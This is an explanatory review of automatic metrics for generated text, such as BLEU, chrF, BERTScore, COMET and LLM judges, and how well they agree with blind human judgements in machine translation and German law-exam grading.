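# Automatic scores and blind human judgement of generated text, and the shortcuts that make scores mislead

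## How automatic scores and blind human rankings work

An automatic metric for generated text is a program that gives a numerical score to text that another program wrote. Researchers use these metrics for machine translations, summaries, image captions, answers to questions and dictionary definitions. Most metrics measure how close the output is to a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. Automatic metrics became common in machine translation in the early 2000s and spread because human judges are slow and expensive. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) estimated that judging the summaries for one evaluation conference by hand, even on a few simple questions, would take more than 3,000 hours.

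An automatic metric is useful only if its scores can stand in for human judgements. Researchers therefore test metrics against those judgements, ideally from people who do not know which system or person wrote each text. The two sometimes agree well, but an output can also gain or keep a high score without being any more useful to a reader. Anything that makes this possible is a shortcut. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know something about how each score is produced and what a figure for "agreement" measures.

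### References, and the example of definitions

The reference is the human text that a metric compares with the generated output. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) points out that almost all commonly used metrics rest on the assumption that an output closer to the reference is better. Some newer metrics use only the input and the output.

In definition generation, a model receives a word, often with a sentence that uses it, and writes a definition, which researchers compare with a dictionary's. *Definition Modeling* (Noraset, Liang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the task. Its models received only the word and its embedding, a list of numbers that a program derives from the contexts in which the word occurs. The researchers trained them on about 146,000 entries for some 20,000 words from two digital dictionaries, and tested them on words that those entries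 did not define. The best model defined "brawler" as "a person who fights" and "creek" as "a narrow stream of water". For "mathematical" it produced "of or pertaining to the science of mathematics", which relies on a form of the word it should explain.

A single reference is an unreliable standard because two correct answers may have no words in common. One dictionary entry defines "eradication" in four ways, including "a rooting out" and "extirpation". A program that used one of these as the reference and counted shared words would give the other a score of zero.

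### Counting shared words and characters

BLEU, the oldest metric still in wide use, counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain the reasoning behind each part in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. BLEU starts from precision, the share of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to cheat, since "water water water" would get a perfect score against any reference that contains "water". BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting a word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "water" once, the clipped precision is one third.

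Precision also doesn't penalize outputs for being too short, so the one-word output "water" has perfect precision. BLEU therefore multiplies the score by a brevity penalty, a factor below 1 for any output shorter than the reference. Overlong outputs need no separate penalty, because the extra words already lower the precision.

*Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) gives the whole formula:

BLEU = BP · exp( Σ wₙ log pₙ ), with BP = min(1, e^(1 − r/c))

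Here pₙ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n, r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. In the usual setting, n runs from 1 to 4 and each weight wₙ is 1/4, so the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Papers usually multiply the final score by 100.

Suppose the model writes "a narrow stream of water" and the dictionary has "a small natural stream of water". Four of the model's five words match, as do two of its four word pairs ("stream of" and "of water") and one of its three triples, but neither of its two four-word runs does. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four precisions, so the zero for four-word runs makes the whole score 0, even though the definition is good.

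Smoothing replaces the zero with a small positive number, whose size is a convention that varies between implementations. The default in sacreBLEU, a standard implementation, turns the zero here into 1/4, which gives a score of 35 after the brevity penalty of 0.82. Another common method adds one to the numerator and denominator of the precisions for pairs and longer runs, which gives 44. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) found several such variants in use in one small field, the generation of comments for computer code, and warned that the variation makes claimed advances harder to interpret.

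Changing one word of the reference gives "a large natural stream of water", which is a worse definition of "creek" than the model's. It scores 54 without smoothing, because the matching phrase "natural stream of water" raises every n-gram precision.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where these problems are smaller. The program adds up the matches over all the sentences before it divides, so zeros are rare. They also found that short n-grams track what judges call adequacy (whether the content came across), while longer ones track fluency. Even on a whole test set, a BLEU score depends on its settings, so it can't be compared with other scores unless those settings are reported. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored one English–Finnish system at 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Different ways of splitting the text into words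 moved scores by as much as 1.8 points, more than the improvement many papers report.

Lin designed ROUGE for summaries. ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. For the creek definition, ROUGE-1 is 4/6 and ROUGE-2 is 2/5. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score, but ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the first and 0.5 to the second.

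Word matching treats "kill" and "killed" as unrelated, which is a serious fault in languages with many endings. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, combined two kinds of unit: sequences of one to six characters, and single words and word pairs. The program averages the precisions P and the recalls R over all these lengths and joins them in an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The default setting, β = 2, gives recall more weight than precision. Popović had seen that word-only scores were often too low for translations that people rated highly, and suspected that character-only scores were sometimes too high. Adding the short word sequences moved the scores towards the middle and made them match human ratings slightly better.

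Three related metrics are also common. METEOR matches single words but also accepts stems, synonyms and paraphrases from outside lists. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference and divides that count by the reference's length. CIDEr was made for image captions and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the references.

### Embeddings and trained metrics

Embedding similarity tries to get away from spelling. A model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

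cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each vector's direction depends on the model and its training texts, so the same two definitions can be close together under one model and further apart under another.

One vector for a whole sentence is coarse. BERTScore compares the texts token by token instead, a token being a word or a piece of one. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, take the embeddings from BERT or a similar language model, in which the vector for a token depends on the words around it. For every token of the reference the program finds the output token with the highest cosine, and the average of these best cosines is recall. It then does the same from the output's side for precision, and combines the two:

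F = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

BERTScore is meant to avoid the sort of mistake that Zhang and colleagues report in BLEU and METEOR. With the reference "people like foreign cars", both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can also be set to give rare words more weight.

In the creek example, "narrow" can now get partial credit for its similarity to "small", but so can "large", because words of opposite meaning tend to occur in the same contexts. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that embedding metrics may treat a sentence and its negation as similar. The BERTScore formula also allows two tokens to be matched to the same token in the other text.

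Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow band, which makes them look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They score a million pairs of unrelated sentences, take the average score, b, as the floor, and report (score − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.93 would become 0.53. Rescaling doesn't change the order of systems.

Unlike the metrics described so far, a trained metric learns from human judgements of quality. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) presents one for translation that takes the source, the output and a reference. A multilingual language model turns each text into a vector. The program combines the output and reference vectors with the products and absolute differences between output and source and between output and reference, then passes the result to a small neural network. Training adjusts the network, and after a first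 pass the language model as well, to minimise the mean squared error between the predicted scores and the scores people gave. A second design learns from rankings by adjusting the vectors so that the translation people preferred lies nearer to the source and the reference than the one they rejected.

What a trained metric measures depends on how people judged the text it was trained on. Rei and colleagues trained one version of COMET on 173,000 translations with a record of how much editing each needed, and another on only 12,000 translations in which trained annotators had marked the errors. The two performed about equally well for most language pairs, so careful judgements seem to make up for having far fewer examples. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) also describes a version that doesn't use a reference. Zhang and colleagues raise the concern that trained metrics may do poorly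 on kinds of text absent from their training ratings. For example, a metric trained on news translations may do poorly on dictionary definitions.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade output. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible inputs: the context (what the system was asked to do), the criteria, a reference, and the output. Only the output is required. The judge returns a score for one text or a preference between two, often with a written explanation.

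LLM judges are attractive because a researcher can ask them about accuracy alone, or about whether a definition would help a learner. Formulas based on overlap can't take such requests. But Oliva and colleagues report that different prompts can give different scores for the same quality of the same text, and that asking the judge to explain its rating improved the match with people in one study. They also list biases, including favouring longer answers and text of a kind familiar to the model. In the comparisons they review, LLM judges generally match people better than the older metrics do, though in one broad comparison the correlations were still only low to moderate and varied a great deal between methods. Researchers should report the model's name and version and the full prompt with a judge's score, for the same reason that they should report the settings with a BLEU score, and the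 need is greater for LLM judges.

### How people judge

"Human judgement" covers several different procedures, and a metric can agree with one and not with another.

In a rating, a person gives a mark to a single output. The main form in machine translation is direct assessment, in which the judge picks a point on a continuous scale. In a more laborious form, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the annotator marks each error and its severity, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains in its account of COMET's training data. In the scheme of Rei and colleagues, a major error counts five times as much as a minor one and a critical error ten times as much, relative to the length of the sentence.

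In a ranking, the person sees several outputs for the same input and puts them in order. This is easier to do consistently than scoring, since nobody has to decide what a score of 70 means. Ranking four definitions of one word also yields six pairwise comparisons. But a ranking doesn't show how good any output is. The winner may be the best of four bad definitions, and the gap between first and second may be large or small. Popović recounts that WMT, the annual machine translation conference, used rankings as its official human judgement from 2008 until 2016 and then changed to direct assessment.

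When WMT's metric testers had few ratings per sentence, they turned the ratings into rankings and dropped any pair whose ratings differed by 25 points or less. This was sensible, because small differences are mostly noise, but it also made the test easier for the metrics by removing pairs with close ratings.

A blind design hides who or what wrote each text. The organisers usually also shuffle the order, so that the same system is not always in the first column, and they may mix in human-written texts. A judge who knows that a definition comes from a respected dictionary will probably read it charitably, and a judge who built one of the systems is even more prone to bias. Blinding does not hide style, so if one system always opens with the same stock phrase, an attentive judge will recognise it after several items.

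Human judgements also depend on what the judges are shown. Judges who see a translation without its source text can assess little beyond whether it reads well, and may not notice that it left out a clause. Papineni and colleagues had twenty people judge Chinese–English translations, ten who knew only English and ten native Chinese speakers who knew both languages. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the English-only group's judgements and 0.96 with the bilingual group's. The study compared only five translators, three systems and two humans, so the difference between these correlations doesn't mean much.

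Showing judges a reference gives an advantage to metrics that also measure closeness to one. In the summary evaluations that Lin used to test ROUGE, judges estimated how much of one human-written summary's content each output covered, so they too were measuring closeness to a reference. Judges may do this even when they aren't asked to. Coughlin (2003), who compared 124 human evaluations of machine translation with automatic scores, suggested that people who lack context or expertise fall back on something much like counting matching n-grams. In that case, high agreement between metric and judges is a poor sign, because the judges could do no better than the metric.

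In all these procedures, people give their opinion of the text. Another approach is to test what the text helps them do, such as whether someone who has read a definition can then use the word correctly. Gehrmann and colleagues stress the value of such tests and cite a count in which the evaluations of about 75 per cent of published systems relied on judging the text by itself. They also cite an experiment on generated descriptions, which found that how closely a system's output resembles human writing may be unrelated to how well people perform with its help.

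### Putting a number on agreement

Suppose that people have rated the outputs of four systems and a metric has scored the same outputs. The averages, invented for the purpose, are these:

| System | People's average rating | Metric's average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 34 |
| C | 66 | 36 |
| D | 20 | 10 |

People order the systems A, B, C, D. The metric orders them A, C, B, D. Four systems make six pairs, and the two orders agree on five of them, all except B and C. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in agreement, 5/6 or 83 per cent. Kendall's τ subtracts the pairs in disagreement:

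τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67

When there are no ties the two figures carry the same information, since accuracy is (τ + 1)/2. The conversion is useful for reading published tables. In the tests of Rei and colleagues on single English–German sentences BLEU reached a τ of 0.248, which sounds like a quarter of the way to perfection and means that it picked the better translation about 62 times in 100, where a coin would manage 50. (Their formula counts a tie in the metric's scores as a disagreement. Other versions of τ treat ties differently, so figures from different papers may not match.)

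Spearman's correlation also uses only the order. It squares the distance each system moved between the two rankings, so one large move lowers the correlation more than several small ones. Here B and C each moved one place, and the correlation is 0.80.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For the table it is 0.99. The same data thus give 0.67, 0.80 or 0.99 depending on the statistic, and a paper that reports only the last will look the most impressive. The 0.99 is due largely to system D, which is so bad that any metric would give it a low score, and one such outlier is enough to determine the line. Without D, Pearson's correlation falls to 0.82 and τ to 0.33.

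Another problem is that four systems is a very small sample. There are 24 ways to order them, and four of those have at most one pair in the wrong order. A metric that assigned random scores would therefore reach a τ of 0.67 or better one time in six. Real tests are often not much larger. The translation data that Zhang and colleagues used had five to sixteen systems per language pair. To get around this, they created thousands of artificial systems, each a random mixture of the real systems' sentences.

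Everything in the table is at system level, meaning that each system's scores are averaged before systems are compared. Segment-level agreement measures whether the metric orders single outputs as people do, for example two translations of the same sentence. It is nearly always lower. A metric whose errors on individual sentences are random in direction can still get the averages right, because the errors cancel over two thousand sentences. If the errors all favour one system, they do not cancel, and the average looks precise but is wrong.

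A metric only needs to be accurate at the system level to help choose between two finished translation systems. It has to be accurate on individual texts to pick the best of ten candidate definitions for one word, or to decide which answers a person should check. According to Oliva and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE were originally tested only at the system level, so those tests don't justify using them to score a single sentence or definition.

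### Why people's agreement with one another is the yardstick

A segment-level correlation of 0.45 between a metric and a person may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how closely a second person would have agreed with the first. Inter-annotator agreement measures this. For marks and rankings, researchers use the same correlations as above. For labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", they often use kappa, which takes the share of cases on which two judges agree and adjusts it for the agreement expected by chance.

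Errors in judges' marks limit how closely a metric can correlate with them. Suppose each judge's mark is the text's true quality plus a personal error, the errors are independent and equally large, and two judges' marks correlate at 0.5. A metric that always returned the true quality would then correlate with a single judge's marks at √0.5, or about 0.71. A metric could exceed this only by sharing that judge's errors. Averaging several judges' marks cancels part of the error and raises the limit, to about 0.89 for four judges.

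A metric can correlate better with one person's ratings than a second person's ratings do, even if it is no better than people at assessing text. This happens most easily when the metric is compared with the average of four judges, while each human judge is compared with only one other. The fair method is to set one judge aside and compare both that judge and the metric with the average of the other three.

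The assumption that a text has a single true quality is doubtful. One reader wants a definition short enough to take in at a glance, and another wants it exact enough to rule out every word with a similar meaning. If they give "a narrow stream of water" different marks, neither is wrong, and the average matches neither reader's judgement.

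## Machine translation, where metrics have been tested most

The WMT conference runs a yearly competition between translation systems and a second one between the metrics that score them. At the October 2026 conference, the best large language models used as judges matched the human scores more closely than the older metrics did, both when ordering whole systems and when scoring single passages. A year earlier they had led only on whole systems, while much simpler programs, including one that counts shared characters, did better on single passages. Better judges probably explain only part of the improvement, because the organisers had also changed the references and the way they measure agreement.

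### How WMT tests a metric

For the 2025 metrics task, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues collected the output of about 20 translation systems for each of 16 language pairs (*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, 2025). A program selected source texts that looked hard to translate from news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts. Automatic scores helped decide which systems went forward, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that such scores may favour systems that use a metric to select their outputs.

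Annotators then mark the errors in each translation. Two of the 2025 language pairs used MQM, in which the annotator also names the kind of each error and a formula calculates the score. With the usual weights, a passage with one major and two minor errors gets −5 − 1 − 1 = −7, whatever the annotator thinks of it overall. The other fourteen pairs used ESA, or Error Span Annotation, in which the annotator marks errors as minor or major without naming their kind, then scores the translation on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good". With ESA, two annotators who mark the same errors can therefore give different scores.

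In 2026 WMT moved to a contrastive form of ESA, which shows several translations of the same document side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it on English–Japanese translations by nine systems and one human. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut annotation time from 78 to 54 seconds per passage, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. The scale now moves in steps of 5 and has fuller descriptions. For example, a score of 65 to 80 means that a translation needs only light proofreading.

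The annotators in that trial were professional translators, like those WMT uses. They get guidelines and the source document. WMT (2026) defines a minor error as one that leaves the core message intact and a major error as one that confuses or misrepresents it. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that if the source was a video or a screenshot, annotators judge the translation against that, and that they also see the instructions the translation systems received. They are not told which system or person produced a translation. They work from the source and not from a reference, so the procedure doesn't give metrics the advantage they get when judges see a reference.

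The last step is to compare each metric's scores with the annotators'. WMT used to do this with Pearson's correlation, until Mathur and colleagues showed in 2020 how strongly it depends on outlying systems, as *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts. Pairwise accuracy replaced it for some years, but it treats a hair's breadth between two systems like a wide gap. The current measure for whole systems is soft pairwise accuracy, or SPA. For every pair of systems, the organisers compute one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's scores. A value near 0 means that the scores clearly favour the first system, a value near 1 that they clearly favour the second, and a value near 0.5 that they don't settle the matter. SPA is the average, over all pairs, of

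1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Suppose people clearly prefer system A to system B, with a p-value of 0.01. A metric that also rates A higher, but with a p-value of 0.30, scores 0.71 for that pair. A metric that clearly rates B higher, with a p-value of 0.99, scores 0.02. A metric with no information would score about 0.5.

For single passages, the 2025 task compared only translations of the same source. A metric got credit for a pair if its scores ranked the two translations the same way the annotator did, including when both rated them equal. Most metrics almost never produce exact ties, so the organisers set a threshold for each metric and counted any smaller difference in score as a tie.

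### The results of 2025 and 2026

The organisers have published their report on the 2026 task. Its title, as listed in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26*, ends "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reprints some of the report's scores, averaged over eight language pairs. The table shows them beside the 2025 averages for the fourteen pairs with reference translations. Figures can be compared within a column but not between years, because the languages, texts and segment-level measure changed.

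| Metric | 2025, systems | 2025, segments | 2026, systems | 2026, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (characters only) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
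| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 was the best metric at ranking systems, but on single passages it scored below a character-counting metric. The highest score there, 0.558, went to YiSi-1, an embedding metric from 2019 that works much like BERTScore. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. They suggest several possible causes, including the difficulty and length of the passages, the smaller number of passages, and the wider range of languages.

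Their figures suggest that the language models also did poorly because they gave too many translations the same score. The organisers included a control metric that sees only the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and always predicts a tie. It is right only when the annotator also gave equal scores, so its score of 0.193 must be the share of tied pairs. Random guessing that never predicted a tie would get half of the remaining pairs right, for a score of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored lower than that, at 0.352, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176, about the same as the control. It's unlikely that these models judge translations worse than chance, since both ranked whole systems quite well (0.833 and 0.730). Frequent ties would explain the low scores, because a predicted tie counts as a mistake whenever the annotator scored the two translations differently, and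 the organisers' threshold can add ties but can't remove them.

Such a judge can still rank systems correctly even if it is wrong about most passages. Suppose it gives 90 to every sound passage and 60 to every passage with a serious error. System A makes serious errors in 10 passages out of 100, and system B makes them in 20 different passages. The averages are 87 and 84, so the judge correctly ranks A first. But it gives both systems 90 on the remaining 70 passages. If annotators see small differences in all of those, the judge is wrong about all 70.

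Some metrics also had more information than others. chrF, BLEU and BERTScore could compare each translation with a professional translator's version (the reference), while the twelve general-purpose models that the organisers prompted had only the source text. One team entered the same judge, built on OpenAI's o3, with and without the reference. On single passages it scored 0.499 without the reference and 0.549 with it, close to chrF's score, so even then language models did not always do badly on single passages. With the reference, the judge also had the best overall average of any metric in the task.

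A reference helps a metric only if the reference is good. Annotators put the human reference alone in the top group in five language pairs, and in the middle of the field in three others (in English–Chinese it ranked between 11th and 13th out of 19). System-level agreement with human judgement was lower in the second group than in the first by 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU, but by only 0.030 for GPT-4.1. Several smaller models agreed better with people where the references were poor. The two groups also contain different languages, so reference quality may not account for all of this, but the split between metrics that use a reference and those that don't is what one would expect if poor references were a cause.

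WMT (2026) announced that its references would no longer be translated from scratch. Instead, people would edit machine output, or a program would generate and select the reference. Kanojia and colleagues used a program to build references for 16 language pairs, and annotators later scored some of them as much as 17 points below the strongest competing systems. In the 2026 results, metrics that compare output with these weaker references therefore reward similarity to a mediocre machine translation.

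The new segment-level measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson, also suits language models better. It correlates the gaps between a metric's scores with the gaps between the annotator's scores. A judge that catches large differences but misses small ones can do well on it, though it would have been penalised heavily in 2025. The lead of 0.13 over the best of the older metrics shown is real, but the measure has changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the lead comes from better models. Using a language model does not guarantee a good metric. One entry built on Llama 3.3, an older model, scored 0.510 on single passages, well behind chrF, although *Hy-MT3* describes all the metrics based on language models as clearly better than the conventional ones.

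The order of the top metrics for scoring whole systems hardly changed between the two years. Modern judges do only a little better than chrF, which takes almost no compute to run.

In 2025, people were still clearly better than metrics at spotting some of the worst failures. Some systems answered in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues used an F-score to measure how well each metric picked out translations that the first annotator had scored below 10. For Bhojpuri, a second annotator reached 78 per cent, Claude 4 reached 61, GPT-4.1 39 and chrF 36. The organisers chose each metric's best cut-off after the fact, so the metrics would do worse in ordinary use.

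### BLEU's record, and the 2021 study of professional judges

Papineni and colleagues reported near-perfect correlations between BLEU and human judgement in 2002, but the five translators they compared were far apart in quality. BLEU was less reliable when the competitors were closer together or worked in different ways. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes an Arabic–English evaluation from 2005 in which the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result, which presumably made it better English without bringing it any closer to the references. BLEU also underrated an older rule-based system compared with statistical ones.

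All of these studies took the human judgements as given. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) questioned them. Professional translators used MQM to re-annotate the outputs of the top WMT 2020 systems for English–German and Chinese–English, with the whole document in view. WMT had already ranked these systems with the help of crowd workers. The professionals' ranking was substantially different, and they clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones, a gap that the crowd's ratings had not shown. Some metrics based on pretrained embeddings agreed with the professionals' scores more closely than the crowd workers did.

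A metric that agreed perfectly with the crowd in 2020 would thus have ranked the systems in the wrong order according to the professionals, and a better metric would have looked worse because it disagreed with the crowd. The claim that a metric "agrees with humans" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what they were asked to do. Metrics rejected in earlier papers for failing to match crowd ratings may have been more accurate than the crowd.

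Even professionals' results depend on the procedure. In the trial by Zouhar and colleagues, the human translator came fifth out of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three. The scores around those places were only a point or two apart, so the shift is small, but it would be enough to change a headline about whether machines translate better than people. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different protocols and metrics gave inconsistent rankings of systems. In its results, machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy, which is only one part of quality but the one most evaluations stress.

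Even careful annotators agree poorly on single passages. *Hy-MT3* includes a test in which ten annotators with degrees in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Translation experts then revised these scores, and the team averaged the revised scores to make a standard. The team checked how often each annotator's scores put two translations in the same order as the standard. The annotators matched it 54.7 per cent of the time on average, even though it was based on their own scores. The team's own LLM judge matched it 59.9 per cent of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators. The judge's scores for the same translation also varied much less between runs than scores varied between people, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake.

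Other metrics do about as well on this kind of task. Kanojia and colleagues found that three trained metrics that use no reference agreed with the WMT25 human judgements on 56 to 58 per cent of pairs of translations of the same passage. The two tests used different data, so the figures can't be compared closely. Still, they suggest that when both translations are decent, metrics and individual annotators do only a little better than chance.

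Automatic scores match human judgement much better when they are averaged over a system's output. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters correlated better with human judgements of whole systems than human annotators did with one another. This does not necessarily make the models better judges, because a model applies one standard to every passage, while annotators differ in how they judge.

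### How large a difference people can see

A paper may report that a new system beats an old one by 1 BLEU point. Lavie and colleagues estimated how meaningful such differences are, repeating an analysis from the two previous years. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the annotators' scores differed significantly. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant human difference for each size of metric difference, and found the size at which that probability reaches 80 per cent. A second curve gives the probability that a difference is significant by the metric's own scores, which only means that it would probably hold on a new sample of test passages.

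| Metric | Difference people would probably confirm | Difference significant by the metric's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| BERTScore | 0.014 | 0.0029 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 6.1 | 1.5 |

A gain of 1 BLEU point falls between the two columns. It is probably not an accident of the test set, but it is well below the size at which human judges could be expected to confirm it. Many researchers treat a gain of 0.5 BLEU as meaningful, which is below even the lower figure. For most of these metrics the first number is three to five times the second, so passing the usual significance test is much easier than achieving a gain that human judges would be likely to confirm, which is what readers care about.

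A point also means something different on each scale. Papers often multiply COMET scores by 100, which turns the threshold of 0.017 into 1.7 points. A 2-point improvement would then exceed the threshold for COMET-22, fall short of the one for BLEU and be negligible if GPT-4.1 were the judge.

These thresholds are averages over fourteen language pairs and depend on how many passages the annotators scored. With more annotation, people's scores would reveal smaller differences. "Confirm" also refers to the average over a whole test set. Someone who reads one passage from each system often wouldn't notice a difference, since two professionals can differ by 17 points on the same translation. Lavie and colleagues offer the numbers as an aid to intuition and warn against using them in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

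The thresholds also apply only when both systems are scored in the same way. In Post's example, adding a second reference translation was enough to move the same system's BLEU score by more than the 3.0-point threshold.

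## Legal answers graded blind, and why the best metric changes with the task

A translation has to say what its source says, which limits how much two good versions can differ. Other kinds of writing leave more freedom, and the metric that best matches human judgement changes with the task. On German law exams, counting shared words matched the marks of blind graders well, while comparing one embedding per text did not. On paraphrases of Bangla idioms, comparing embeddings matched human judgement well and counting shared words did not.

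### Blind grading of German exam answers

A German law exam describes a set of facts and asks for a written solution in a fixed form. For each legal point, the writer names the rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and states the result. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) gave such exams to twelve language models and tested automatic scores against human grades on a small set of answers.

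The set contains 45 answers to 15 newly written cases. Each case has one answer from a person working without AI, one from a person who could use any language model, and one from a language model alone. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each answer without knowing which kind it was. The person who wrote the case also graded its answers, but not blind, so the comparison excludes those grades. The rubric divides 100 points among ten criteria, with 20 for the right result, 15 for applying the law to the facts, and only 10 for outline, terminology and formal care combined. Even with this detailed rubric, the highest and lowest of the three marks for an answer differed by 24 points on average.

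The table shows each score's Pearson correlation with the average of the three blind marks. The number of answers is in brackets, because Nagl and colleagues did not run every metric on every answer.

| Score | Answers by people | Answers by models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 (30) | 0.70 (15) | 0.70 (45) |
| ROUGE | 0.67 (30) | 0.68 (15) | 0.68 (45) |
| METEOR | 0.71 (30) | 0.78 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
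| BERTScore | – | 0.59 (15) | 0.59 (15) |
| MoverScore | 0.87 (7) | 0.85 (15) | 0.85 (22) |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.53 (7) | −0.01 (15) | 0.32 (22) |
| LLM judge (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.76 (30) | 0.64 (15) | – |

MoverScore is the exception among the embedding metrics. Like BERTScore, it compares texts token by token. But it calculates the smallest total change needed to turn all of one text's tokens into the other's, so it can't match the same token repeatedly without a penalty.

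The middle column is the fairest comparison because every metric there scored the same 15 answers. All the samples are small, though. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.51 to 0.82 for a correlation of 0.70 over 45 answers, and about −0.12 to 0.65 for a correlation of 0.32 over 22 answers. These intervals overlap, so the gap between word overlap and sentence embeddings is probable but not certain. Surprisingly, all three word-overlap metrics beat the LLM judge on the answers by models, but the same caution applies.

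Still, these correlations are high. Individual reviewers' marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.63, which implies that a fourth reviewer would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.73. METEOR, which measures shared words and doesn't assess legal reasoning, reached 0.72. Either shared words are a very good sign of legal quality, or something else in the texts affected both METEOR's scores and the reviewers' marks.

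### Why shared words tracked the marks

The rubric and the automatic metrics both use the model solution that came with each case as a benchmark. Under the rubric, marks for the result depend on agreeing with that solution or properly defending an alternative, and marks for completeness depend on spotting the problems it discusses. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR compare the answer with the same document. Nagl and colleagues accept that some correlation is therefore to be expected from any valid grader. But the shared reference can't explain why some metrics did so much better than others, because sentence-embedding similarity used it too and did badly.

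METEOR's ranking closely follows answer length. The top nine of the twelve models are in the same order whether sorted by the average length of their exam answers or by their average METEOR score. They run from Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 2,355 words and a score of 0.270, down to Qwen3.5-122B, with 1,022 words and 0.149. Nagl and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.63 between METEOR's ranking and the LLM judge's. Ranking the models by word count alone gives the same correlation with the judge.

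METEOR tends to score longer answers higher because it gives most of its weight to recall, and longer answers usually contain more of the model solution's words. BLEU's brevity penalty also lowers the scores of answers shorter than the model solution. Reviewers have a legitimate reason to prefer longer answers too, because discussing five of a case's problems takes more words than discussing two. But length alone doesn't earn high marks. In a larger set of 581 published exams, 992 of 6,959 answers were over 2,000 words long but got at most half marks from the LLM judge for applying the law and for depth.

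A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would agree if length played no part. If x is the metric, y the grade and z the length, it is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Nagl and colleagues report that controlling for length weakened the link between word overlap and grades but did not remove it. They describe this result only in words, so the remaining link could be strong or weak. Suppose BLEU and the grade correlate at 0.70. The partial correlation is 0.53 if each also correlates with length at 0.6, but only 0.17 if each correlates with length at 0.8.

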